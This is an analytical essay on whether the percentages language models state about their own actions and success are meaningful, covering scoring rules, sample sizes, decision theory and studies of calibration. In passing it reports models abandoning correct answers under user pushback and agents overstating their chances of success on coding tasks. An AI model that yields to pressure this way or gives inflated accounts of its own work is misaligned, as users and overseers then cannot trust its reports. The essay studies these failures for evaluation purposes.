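# False precision in the probabilities language models state about their own actions

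## What a stated probability claims and how it can be checked

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce text by predicting how a piece of writing continues. People often ask them how likely something is, and they usually answer with a percentage. The question may be about the world, an answer the model has just given, or the model's own behaviour, such as whether it will finish a task, refuse a request, or give way when a user insists. A *stated probability* is a number that a model writes in reply to such a question. Researchers also call it "verbalised probability" or "verbal confidence". A *self-prediction* is the model's answer to a question that describes a situation and asks what the model would do in it.

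Self-predictions would be valuable if they were accurate. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) points out that behavioural tests cover only a small fraction of the settings in which people use a model. Long tasks with tools are also expensive to stage, while asking a model what it would do costs almost nothing.

Suppose a firm has a language model check its accounts, and an auditor asks the model how likely it would be to report a user it caught committing fraud. The model writes "73%". The figure alone doesn't specify what kind of claim this is, so it is unclear what would make the claim true, even though it looks definite.

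### Three readings of 73%

A tester will probably read the number as a forecast that the model will report the fraud in about 73 of every 100 runs in which a user commits it. That forecast needs a *reference class*, the set of prompts and runs being counted. The fraud might involve a padded taxi receipt or a looted pension fund. The model might have an email tool or only a chat window, and "report" might mean telling a manager or telling the police. Each choice can change the *measured rate*, which is how often the model takes the action when a tester runs it repeatedly on a defined set of prompts. Blandfort and Pawar fix the class before measuring. In their test of sycophancy, one "condition" is a single subject from a standard exam-style benchmark, and the rate is how often the model abandons a correct answer on that subject after the user pushes back.

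A stated probability can be accurate for a type of problem overall but badly wrong for a particular problem of that type. In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained GPT-3, an early model, to state its confidence in its answers to arithmetic problems. The target confidence for each answer was the share of problems of that type that GPT-3 answered correctly. They noted that "10 × 10 = 100" could therefore get a low confidence, because GPT-3 got most two-digit multiplications wrong.

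The 73% may instead express a degree of belief about one case, this user and this fraud. In *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) trace the two readings to the two main schools of statistics, the frequentist, which defines probability as relative frequency under repetition, and the Bayesian, which defines it as degree of belief. A single outcome cannot refute a 73% degree of belief, since both reporting and not reporting are compatible with it. A checker has to pool many such statements and compare them with the outcomes, or look at the choices that are supposed to be based on them.

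Third, the number could describe a plan to act at random, as when a goalkeeper decides to dive left six times in ten so that strikers can't find a pattern. People tend to overlook this reading because they rarely mean it themselves. On this reading, 73% is a policy the model has to carry out, not a prediction of something already settled. There is reason to doubt that models could do this unaided, since the leading models in *Do Language Models Mix?* (2026) nearly always took the more likely option when told to act with a given probability.

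Suppose a tester runs the fraud scenario a thousand times and the model reports the fraud every time. The fault depends on what the stated probability meant. If it was a forecast of how often the model would report, it was too low. If it was a plan to report that often, the model didn't carry it out. If it was a degree of belief, it was too cautious, though perhaps reasonable given the information the model had.

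### How a model comes to write "73%"

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. Given a stretch of text, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities for what comes next. If token k has the score xₖ, its probability is

exp(xₖ/T) / Σᵢ exp(xᵢ/T)

where T, the *temperature*, is a setting that the user or operator chooses. A low temperature piles almost all the probability onto the highest-scoring token, and a high one spreads it out. The software then draws a token by a weighted lottery, adds it to the text, and feeds the longer text back in. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, describe the process for the question of how confident the model is that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*. The first draw gives "99", the second gives "%", and the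 result reads as a confidence of 99%.

The 73% that the auditor reads is easy to confuse with the probability that the model would write "73". The second probability might be one in five, with "75" and "80" accounting for most of the rest, so an auditor who asked again would probably get a different figure.

A thermometer's display is physically linked to the temperature, but nobody designed the model to store its chance of reporting fraud and copy that value into its answer. Something inside the model may still track that chance and shape the words, but this needs evidence, and a fluent answer is not evidence of it. Keeling and Street argue that even if a model has degrees of belief (which they consider plausible but unproven), its reports are randomly sampled, so a single report cannot be a direct reading of a belief. Asking a hundred times helps somewhat. If most of the replies fall between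 93% and 97%, one might infer a confidence of about 95%. But the spread of the replies depends on the sampling temperature and on whether the software excludes unlikely tokens before sampling, both of which are set outside the model. Keeling and Street suggest sampling from the full distribution at the temperature used in training, usually 1, as the least distorting choice. Even then, they say, there is no positive account of why the replies should track an inner degree of confidence.

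Besides asking a model to state its confidence, researchers can ask it the same question many times and count how often the same answer returns, or look up the probability it gives to the token "True" after a claim. Lin and colleagues wanted the model to state its confidence in words because the probability of an answer's tokens measures how likely a particular wording is. If a claim has fifty paraphrases, each may be improbable even if the model would firmly assert the claim. Written numbers avoid that problem, but after its training, GPT-3 seemed to write a given percentage, such as 96%, only if that exact figure had appeared in its training examples. The absence of a percentage from its answers would then reflect a gap in those examples rather than the model's confidence.

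If researchers ask a model a hundred times whether it would report a fraud and it answers "yes" 73 times, they have measured how often it gives that answer. Measuring how often it would actually report the fraud requires putting it in the situation a hundred times and counting the reports.

A person faces a given decision only once, but a tester can run a model on exactly the same prompt many times, so even a single case has a measurable rate. At temperature zero, the software always picks the top-scoring token, so that rate is at or very near 0 or 1. A stated 73% for that prompt can then at best express uncertainty about which of the two it will be.

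### Scoring the numbers

*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies. For every probability p that a calibrated forecaster states, the events given that probability happen a fraction p of the time, so about 70% of the events given 70% happen. *Discrimination* is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. A forecaster can do perfectly on one and very badly on the other. The table below uses invented data, in which two forecasters predict whether a model will report the fraud in each of ten situations, and the model does so in seven.

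| Situation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model reports? | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Forecaster A | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Forecaster B | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% | 85% | 85% | 85% |

Forecaster A is perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts don't show which situations are risky. Forecaster B separates the situations without error but is overconfident about the last three, where it states a probability of 85% and the observed frequency is zero.

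The usual score for discrimination is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It measures how often a randomly chosen case where the event happened has a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen case where it did not, counting ties as half. A scores 0.5, which is chance level, and B scores 1, the maximum.

The common measure of calibration is the *expected calibration error*. The analyst sorts the forecasts into bins by stated probability, finds the gap in each bin between the average stated probability and the observed frequency, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of forecasts. A's error is 0, and B's is 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.85 = 0.29. Small bins produce gaps by luck alone. With twenty forecasts in a bin at 70%, a perfectly calibrated forecaster still shows an average gap of about 8 percentage points. The measure is also not a proper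 scoring rule, meaning one under which forecasters do best by stating what they really expect. Forecaster A got a perfect score by repeating the average. Lin and colleagues say that their own close variant of the measure is not a proper scoring rule either.

The *Brier score* is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that does not. Lower scores are better. It is a proper scoring rule and combines both qualities, so it is a good overall measure but does not show which quality is lacking. A scores 0.210 and B 0.219, nearly the same, for opposite reasons. A's fault is more serious, because someone who noticed B's pattern could read every 95% as "yes" and every 85% as "no" and have perfect forecasts, while no relabelling of A's ten identical numbers could separate the events that happen from those that do not.

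Predictions of a rate, rather than a single yes or no, need slightly different scores. Blandfort and Pawar compare a predicted rate with a measured one for each condition and report three figures. The correlation across conditions measures discrimination, and a method that gives the same number everywhere scores zero on it. The mean absolute error shows how far off the predictions are, and the signed bias is negative when they run too low. They also calculate a *noise ceiling*, the correlation that a perfect predictor would reach given the random error in the measured rates. Without it, a reader can't tell whether a low correlation means that the model cannot predict its own behavior or that the tester ran too few trials to measure the rates accurately.

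None of these scores shows how a model arrived at its stated probability. Lin and colleagues point out that a model could be well calibrated because it imitates a calibrated person, without having that person's beliefs.

### What the second digit costs

*False precision* is stating a number more finely than the information behind it supports. Ulmer and colleagues, summarising work in linguistics, report that people take round numbers, such as multiples of five, as approximate, but assume that someone worked out a figure like 52. Rounding 52 to 50 is usually acceptable, but reporting 50 as 52 can mislead. By that convention, stating "73%" makes a stronger claim than stating "about 70%", and it rules out 70%.

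How much evidence would it take to back up the exclusion? Suppose that the model's true rate of reporting is 73% and that a tester wants to show it is not 70%. The usual standards are a 5% risk of seeing a difference where there is none (a two-sided test at the 5% significance level) and an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real (80% power). These correspond to the multipliers 1.96 and 0.84, and the number of runs is

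n = [(1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30) + 0.84 × √(0.73 × 0.27)) / 0.03]² ≈ 1,800.

The 0.03 at the bottom is the gap between the two rates. Because the formula squares it, halving the gap roughly quadruples the work. The same calculation for other rivals to 73% gives:

| Rate to exclude | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | about 35 |
| 60% | about 105 |
| 70% | about 1,800 |
| 72% | about 15,700 |

A few dozen runs are enough to show that the model reports more often than not. With 100 runs, a respectable number for a single scenario, the 95% confidence interval around 73% is about 64% to 82%. Distinguishing 73% from 72% or 74% takes more runs than most evaluations use for a whole set of behaviours.

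These figures understate the number of runs needed, because they assume that runs are independent. If the 1,800 runs consist of 180 fraud scenarios with ten runs each, and differences between scenarios account for half the variation in outcomes, they carry about as much information on the overall rate as 330 independent runs. The figures also assume that the measured rate is tested against a fixed value of 70%. Comparing two measured rates, such as those of two models, takes about 3,550 runs for each.

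A model's 73% might not be false precision, since the model could conceivably have information about itself that an outside observer could gather only through thousands of runs. But stating the second digit is a strong claim, and the burden of proof is on whoever wants to use it. The experiments in *Rescaling confidence* (2026) show that models asked for a whole number from 0 to 100 concentrate their answers on a few round values, which is an early reason to doubt that the second digit is meaningful.

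### Can an agent put a probability on its own choice?

So far, this section has treated the 73% as an ordinary forecast that happens to be about the forecaster. Some philosophers hold that this is a mistake when the forecaster also decides what to do. Their argument comes from decision theory and concerns agents in general.

Spohn (1977), in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, held that a sound model of a decision must contain no probabilities for the acts among which the agent is choosing. The agent chooses by considering what each act would lead to and how much it would like the results. It takes the act it likes most, so the act's probability has no effect on the choice and cannot be inferred from the agent's choices or preferences.

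Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, adds an argument based on bets. It assumes that an agent's degree of belief in an outcome is the rate at which it would bet on that outcome. Suppose an agent choosing between a and b prefers a, and is offered a bet that pays one unit if it does a. Because the agent controls whether it does a, it can take the bet and do a, which leaves it better off at any price below one unit. Its fair betting rate for a is therefore 1. It is then certain that it will do a, so b is no longer a serious possibility and a rule for choosing between them has no use. Levi concludes that anyone who wants to use rules of choice should refuse to assign probabilities to the options being considered. He does not call such probabilities contradictory, and an agent might have them while deliberating, but they would be "a useless epiphenomenon". If the argument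 holds, a deliberating agent cannot use a figure such as 73% for its own choice, because its betting rates for the options must be 0 and 1.

Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, rejects both the conclusion and most of the steps. He denies that degrees of belief are betting rates, especially when the bet interferes with its own outcome. He is confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but a million-dollar bet on it would keep him awake until five. He also denies that a rational agent must be certain of choosing rationally. Even an agent that was certain of this would need time to work out which option is rational, and the others would remain open until then. Against Spohn, he points to theories in which the disputed probabilities play a role. In Brian Skyrms's model of deliberation, an agent starts with probabilities for its options, raises those of the options that look better than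 its present state of indecision, and repeats this until one of them is close to 1.

His positive case, which is simpler, is that an agent still deciding is uncertain what it will do, and that probability is the best theory of uncertainty. The agent also has evidence, such as its past choices in similar situations. If someone is torn between two job offers and one improves by $10,000 a year, they may well think they are more likely than before to take it, even though they are still deciding.

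For agents that need time to think, Hájek has the stronger argument about certainty, but part of the opposing view still holds. Liu and Price (2019) note in *Heart of DARCness* that James Joyce, usually counted among Levi's opponents, agrees that it is always a fallacy to reason from "I am likely to do this" to "I should do this". They propose that an agent's probability for its act is suspended while it deliberates, like the arrival time on an airport board while the flaps are still turning. The earlier probability may still be recorded somewhere, and whether to call it a degree of belief is then largely a question of terminology.

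Much of the difficulty goes away when answering the question doesn't also make the choice. Liu and Price imagine a bed and breakfast owner who asks a guest whether they will have toast and whether they expect to order toast tomorrow. The first question calls for a decision, so a guest who says yes has ordered toast, while the second calls for a forecast, which may be wrong without the guest having broken their word. Levi accepts such forecasts. Replying to Rabinowicz (2002), whose *Does practical deliberation crowd out self-prediction?* had challenged his argument from bets, he said that an agent who is not deliberating, and has only the bet to consider, may well assign probabilities to what it will do. Spohn also allows them, but he thinks that someone who says in advance that they are very unlikely to wear shorts outdoors next winter is really estimating how unlikely they are to face a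 situation in which shorts would be the best choice.

An auditor who asks the fraud question in a fresh conversation, with no fraud in front of the model, is asking it to predict a possible later choice. Neither Levi nor Spohn objects to a probability in that case. On Spohn's reading, the model's 73% probability of reporting would be an estimate of the share of fraud cases in which reporting is best. This is close to a frequency over a reference class, and a tester can check it as one.

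If the model is asked for a probability in the same conversation, just before it has to act, the number may reflect a decision the model has partly made. The number also becomes part of the text from which the model computes its next tokens, so writing "73%" can change the probability of what follows. If the model's actions then match the number, this might show only that the model stayed consistent with its own text. Asking in a separate conversation prevents this influence, because the runs used to measure how often the model takes the action never contain the number. However, this method can't show whether seeing the number would have affected the model's choice.

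### What the evidence has to settle

A stated probability has to pass three tests, and it can pass one but fail the next. First, it must be accurate, which means it matches the measured rate and is higher where the rate is higher. Second, its digits must be informative, so that a reader who sees 73% learns something that "about 70%" or "probably" would not have conveyed. Third, the choice must be determined by the stated probability.

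A stated probability is *action-guiding* if the model's choices shift systematically with it. This is easiest to see near a *decision threshold*, the probability at which the better choice switches from one option to another, given the stakes. Suppose a model gains one point for a correct answer, loses three for a wrong one and scores nothing for *abstention* (declining to answer). Answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above 75%, so the model should abstain if it states 73% and answer if it states 77%. If the threshold were 50%, it should answer in both cases, and the difference between the two numbers would not matter.

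## How well models forecast whether they will succeed

Stated probabilities are easiest to check when a model estimates the chance that its answer is right or that it will complete a task, because someone can mark the answer or run the code and record success or failure. Most of the evidence on calibration therefore concerns success rather than conduct, such as reporting a fraud. If models forecast their own success badly, even though feedback on it is plentiful, there is less reason to trust their forecasts of behaviour that nobody has scored.

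### Early work, 2022 and 2023

Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 on about 10,000 addition and subtraction problems, then tested it on other kinds of arithmetic. On questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime number below 208, its stated probabilities had a Brier score of 0.220, better than the 0.341 it would have scored by always repeating the one number that best fitted the training problems. On multiplication and division, though, it did no better than the constant number (0.155 against 0.153). It was also underconfident on the questions with several right answers, because it got far more of them right than it had of the training problems and its stated confidence didn't rise enough to match.

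By 2023 companies were training chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the replies that people prefer. This seemed to damage the calibration of the probabilities that the models assign to their own answers. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) asked such models, without further training, to state the probability that their answers were correct. They compared these stated probabilities with another measure of confidence, how often the model gave the same answer in ten attempts. On trivia questions, GPT-4's stated probabilities had a calibration error of 0.024, against 0.078 for the repeated attempts. On questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, the errors were 0.350 and 0.445. Asking for four guesses, each with a probability, reduced the 0.350 to 0.198, which was still poor.

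Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) got worse results in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, which used eight sets of questions, many requiring reasoning. The average calibration error fell from 0.52 for GPT-3 to 0.18 for GPT-4, but the average AUROC rose only from 0.51 to 0.63. When told to reason step by step, GPT-4 solved 93.6% of a set of school mathematics problems and stated 100% confidence in every answer. Its calibration error was 0.064, close to the ideal of zero, even though giving every answer the same confidence cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

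On the same mathematics problems, the agreement among the older GPT-3.5's repeated answers separated its correct answers from its wrong ones much better than the probability it stated. A single stated probability had an AUROC of 0.55. When Xiong and colleagues instead asked five times and counted how often the answers agreed, a measure they call "consistency", the AUROC was 0.93.

### Confidence after answering

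If a model always states 95% confidence, its calibration improves as its accuracy rises toward 95%. Any claim that overconfidence has shrunk therefore also requires a measure of discrimination, which is how well the stated probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions. Some required spatial reasoning or exact calculation, some asked for a particular word in a well-known book, and some were practically unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, each with a Brier score of 0.103. Opus 4.6 was, if anything, underconfident on all four kinds of question. Five of the 15 models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random and writing 25% each time.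 The worst, at 0.367, was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest Google models in the test.

A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105, about the same as the best models, but got only 70.5% of the answers right, compared with 82.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. If each had given their overall accuracy as the probability that every answer was right, the volunteer would have scored 0.208 and the model 0.143. The volunteer's actual score was about half that benchmark, while the model's was only 28% below it. The volunteer therefore had a much better idea of which answers were wrong, although only one person was tested.

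*Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) provides the clearest sign of improvement. Models had to tell AI-made portraits from natural ones, and most in the June group were overconfident. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, for example, stated an average confidence of 87.5% but was right 58.3% of the time. In the July group, the average confidence of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol differed from its accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was underconfident by 5.7 points. Discrimination also improved, with the best June model 7.8 points more confident when right than when wrong and the best July model 12.4 points more confident. The groups contained different models, some from different companies, so the comparison shows what the leading models could do by July, not how any one model changed.

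The same two July models gave rather different results when Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, had them answer 41 financial questions three times each from a folder of documents. GPT-5.6 Sol stated 90% to 100% confidence in all 123 answers, averaging 98.5%, but got 82.9% right. Fable 5 was close to calibrated when it stated 90% or more, with an average confidence of 94.5% and 94.8% of those answers right. When Sánchez added irrelevant documents to the folder, its average confidence in that range was 93.5%, and 88.9% of the answers were right. When Fable 5 stated confidence in the eighties, about 65% of its answers were right, with or without the irrelevant documents.

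GPT-5.6 Sol's gap of almost 16 points is probably overstated, because the automatic grader rejected some correct answers written in an unexpected form, such as a date in another format. When Sánchez added the missing forms, 46 of about 1,470 marks across six models changed from wrong to right, which raised accuracy by roughly three points on average. A fuller but still provisional re-marking corrects more of these errors. A single figure for GPT-5.6 Sol's overconfidence would still be misleading, because its overconfidence depends heavily on the task.

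### Forecasts before and during a task

All of these numbers came after the model had produced an answer. A forecast made in advance can be based only on the task, but it is more useful to someone deciding whether to give the task to the model.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to forecast their success on 1,140 short programming problems. They told the model not to solve the problem yet, warned it that a later failure would have serious consequences, and asked for only a percentage. In a separate run, the model wrote the program and they tested whether it worked. They switched off the hidden reasoning that newer models do before replying, because a model could have used it to solve the problem and then reported its confidence in a finished answer.

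Every model predicted a higher success rate than it achieved, but most could tell the problems they would solve from those they would fail better than chance. Barkan and colleagues then followed ten OpenAI and Anthropic models through SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software faults, of which they could run 499. A model could make up to 70 tool calls, which are commands to read files, change code or run programs. After each call it had to estimate again its chance of fixing the fault. The results differ by family:

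| Family | Before a short problem | During a long task |
|---|---|---|
| Llama (Meta) | All overconfident; neither overconfidence nor discrimination improves with general capability | Not tested |
| GPT and o1 (OpenAI) | All overconfident; no improvement with capability | Five models tested; only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Discrimination rose in all but GPT-5.1 with reasoning on |
| Claude (Anthropic) | All overconfident, but less so as capability rises. Discrimination also improves, though most models trail several GPT and Llama models | Five models tested; every Sonnet model became more overconfident. Discrimination rose early, then fell below its starting level |

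A model can tell the short problems it will solve from those it will fail without knowing much about itself. Of the 1,140 problems, 271 were solved by every model in the original line-up and 193 by none. On those problems, about four in ten of the total, a forecaster could do well by recognising what is easy or hard for language models in general.

Most models' forecasts did not improve as they became familiar with the long task, although Barkan and colleagues had expected them to. The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to complete and more slowly on tasks they would fail, so their discrimination improved at first, but the difference eventually disappeared. For several of them, discrimination recovered when they were asked to reflect on the submitted work. At that stage, only four of the ten models discriminated significantly better than after their first tool call: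 GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1, and GPT-5.1 with reasoning off. The reasoning models did no better than the others, although one might expect practice at checking their own work to help.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder collection. A second copy of the model, which could read the code but not run it, estimated the chance of success. The first three forecast columns below give its average estimate a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through each task.

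| Model | Tasks solved | 25% through | 50% through | 75% through | After finishing | AUROC before starting | AUROC after finishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Confidence fell during these tasks, whereas the Sonnet models in the earlier study became more confident. A likely reason is that Barkan and colleagues asked the model doing the repair, while here a second copy judged half-finished work that wasn't its own and was told to consider signs of confusion. The drop in confidence was not much use as a warning, because it was similar on successes and failures. Opus 4.5 was too pessimistic at the three-quarter mark, then far too optimistic once it saw a finished patch.

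All three models also distinguished successes from failures slightly better before starting work than after seeing the result. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking patch distracts the models from how hard the task is. With only 100 tasks, the difference could be due to chance. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the 95% interval was 0.50 to 0.75 before starting and 0.46 to 0.70 after finishing.

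Telling the second copy to look for bugs lowered its estimates by up to 15 points. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates fell about equally for good patches (11 points) and bad ones (12 points), so they became less inflated but no better at distinguishing good patches from bad. Standard statistical rescaling of the original estimates worked far better, with a calibration error of 0.01 compared with 0.30 for the bug-finding instruction. The other two models' estimates fell more for bad patches than for good ones, which would make them more informative, but again the sample is too small to be confident of this.

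Later results on long tasks show the same overestimation. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), agents (models that work through a task in many steps with tools) put their chance of success at 77% on average halfway through long searches and 65% at the end, but succeeded in only 31%. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which a model forecast its chances on 87 unsolved conjectures it had picked itself. Its forecasts implied about 54 solutions, and it found nine, though ranking the conjectures by forecast still helped predict which ones it would solve.

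Overconfidence has shrunk for the best models on short questions. It also fell steadily across Claude models on Barkan and colleagues' short programming problems, which is encouraging for long tasks, but the newer Opus 4.5 still overstated its success by 34 points after finishing a SWE-bench Pro task. These gaps don't give a clean trend, because the tasks have become harder as the models have improved, and a model whose stated probabilities barely change looks more overconfident on harder tasks. The long tasks do show that the model's stated probability adjusts far too little to difficulty.

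A record of past results may be a better guide than asking the model. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) compared the two in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. The confidence that models stated after tasks scored 0.72 on average across four models, where higher is better, while an estimate drawn from the retrieved record of earlier tasks scored 0.86. The advantage was largest where a failed attempt showed the model no sign of failure.

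### Rewarding calibration

Developers usually train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess then earns as much as a well-founded answer, and writing "100%" after either costs nothing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a Brier penalty from the usual reward:

R = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and q is the stated probability. A correct answer at q = 90% scores 0.99. A wrong answer scores −0.81 at 90% but only −0.01 at 10%.

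To see why this favours honest reporting, suppose that an answer has a chance p of being right. The average reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q² = p² − (q − p)²

The stated probability q appears only in the last term, which penalizes any distance between q and p. The model therefore does best by stating q = p, which gives it p² on average. Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

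Either of two changes to the reward would remove this second property. With the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by deliberately answering wrongly and stating 0% confidence, a weakness that Damani and colleagues point out in two earlier methods. If a logarithmic penalty, also a proper scoring rule, replaced the Brier penalty, an answer with an even chance of being right, honestly stated at 50%, would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. That is worse than the zero for a deliberate error at 0%.

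The researchers tested the reward on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, using questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, with some of the needed paragraphs removed. They then measured the results on the same kind of question and on six other question sets covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense.

| Training | Accuracy, practised questions | Calibration error | AUROC | Accuracy, six other sets | Calibration error | AUROC |
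|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| With Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

On the questions the model had practised, calibration error almost disappeared, with little loss of accuracy. Its Brier score of 0.21 was less impressive, since writing 62% after every answer would have scored 0.235. The AUROC of 0.69 is stronger evidence that the model had learned to separate good answers from bad ones.

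The gain only partly carried over to new tasks. Discrimination held up well, but stated probabilities were still off by about 21 percentage points on average (a calibration error of 0.21). Training on mathematics gave a similar pattern, with an error of 0.10 on mathematics and 0.25 elsewhere, compared with 0.26 and 0.49 under the ordinary reward. Damani and colleagues describe the remaining error on new tasks as often high. They also tested whether the improvement came from the reward or from the accompanying instruction to reason about uncertainty. Adding the instruction to the ordinarily trained model reduced its error on the kind of question it was trained on from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier penalty had an error of only 0.09 without the instruction, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

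The formula also implies that this kind of training can correct a large exaggeration long before it noticeably improves the second digit. If the true chance is 73%, writing 95% instead lowers the average reward by 0.048, while writing 75% lowers it by 0.0004. The smaller loss is hard to detect because the reward for a single answer at 75% differs by 1.5 points depending on whether the answer is right.

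## Whether the finer digits carry information

To judge whether the second digit of a stated probability carries information, researchers can look at which numbers a model uses when the scale offers many, and at how much accuracy is lost when those numbers are rounded. Both are better evidence than poor calibration, which doesn't settle the question because a forecaster who is always 20 points too confident can still rank every case correctly.

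### The numbers that models choose

In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models 3,136 questions: 1,000 exam questions, 1,319 school mathematics problems and 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. After each answer, the model had to give its confidence as a whole number from 0 (none) to 100 (certainty).

| Model | Favourite value | Share of answers at that value | Share at the top three values | Distinct values used | Accuracy at the favourite value |
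|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42.1% | 85.3% | 21 | 85% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 | 35.6% | 78.2% | 28 | 79% |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51.2% | 88.6% | 19 | 83% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 | 38.9% | 81.5% | 24 | 76% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68.4% | 92.1% | 17 | 79% |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 55.8% | 90.3% | 15 | 71% |

The three most common values make up 78.2% to 92.1% of a model's answers, and the models used only 15 to 28 of the 101 available values. Dai and Wang also report the entropy of the answers, which measures how unpredictable they are. It would be 6.66 bits if all 101 values were equally common, but the reported figures range from 0.95 to 1.88 bits, equivalent to about two to four equally common values. These figures look too low, since the shares in the table imply at least 1.3 bits for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But even 3 bits would correspond to only eight equally common values.

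Accuracy at the value a model gave most often was 10 to 29 points below that value, so easy questions don't seem to explain why much of the scale went unused. If they did, a model that kept writing 95 would be right about 95% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 79% of the items it marked 100 and on 78% of all items, so a rating of 100 gave almost no help in deciding which answers to trust.

That is hard to reconcile with the AUROC of 0.79 that Dai and Wang report for the same model. By their figures, about two thirds of Gemini's wrong answers had a stated confidence of 100, which a right answer can at best tie. This caps the AUROC at about 0.7, so at least one of the numbers must be wrong. The clustering is better supported, because *Rescaling confidence* found it too, but I wouldn't rely heavily on small differences in discrimination from Dai and Wang's paper.

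If a model converted an internal level of confidence to the scale it was given, an unusual scale should produce fewer round numbers. Confidence of 80% on a scale from 0 to 73, for instance, would be about 58. Dai and Wang tried three such scales (0–73, 14–86 and 7–79), and between 68.5% and 82.6% of the answers were still multiples of five, compared with 88.7% to 96.5% on the ordinary scale and about 20% for numbers picked at random. On a scale from 3 to 38, 21.2% of Qwen3-30B's answers fell clearly outside the permitted range. When the scale ran from 60 to 100, with 60 meaning no confidence at all, the models kept writing numbers near the top, and their confidence became a worse guide to which answers were right.

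### A coarser scale works at least as well

To compare scales, Dai and Wang convert every answer to a number between 0 and 1 and use a measure called meta-d′ (pronounced "meta-d-prime"). The analyst picks a cutoff, such as 0.9, and counts everything above it as high confidence. If H is the share of right answers with high confidence and F is the share of wrong answers with high confidence, then

meta-d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)

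where Φ⁻¹ turns a share into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations. If 84% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones get high confidence, meta-d′ is about 1 − 0 = 1. A value of 0 means that high confidence is equally common among right and wrong answers. Dai and Wang then divide by d′, a corresponding measure of performance on the task itself, so that hard and easy questions are comparable. A ratio of 1 means that the stated confidence captures all the information available.

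Averaged over the six models and an older one, Llama 3 8B, the ratio was highest on the 0–20 scale:

| Scale | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–20 | 0–50 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average ratio | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.76 |

All seven models did better on the 0–20 scale than on the 0–100 scale, though the gain for GPT-5.2 was small (0.95 against 0.92). Calibration error also fell, from 0.15 to 0.11 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models' accuracy hardly changed.

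Each step on the 0–20 scale equals five percentage points, so its 21 values match the multiples of five that the models mostly write anyway. Dai and Wang found no measurable loss from removing the finer digits. The models even spread their answers more widely with fewer numbers to choose from. On the exam questions, the entropy of GPT-5.2's answers rose from 1.48 to 2.85 bits.

The size of the advantage is less certain, because the cutoff falls in a different place on each scale. Only a 10 exceeds 0.9 on the 0–10 scale, while both 19 and 20 do on the 0–20 scale. A single cutoff also can't show whether the difference between 72 and 73 is meaningful, because both are on the same side of it.

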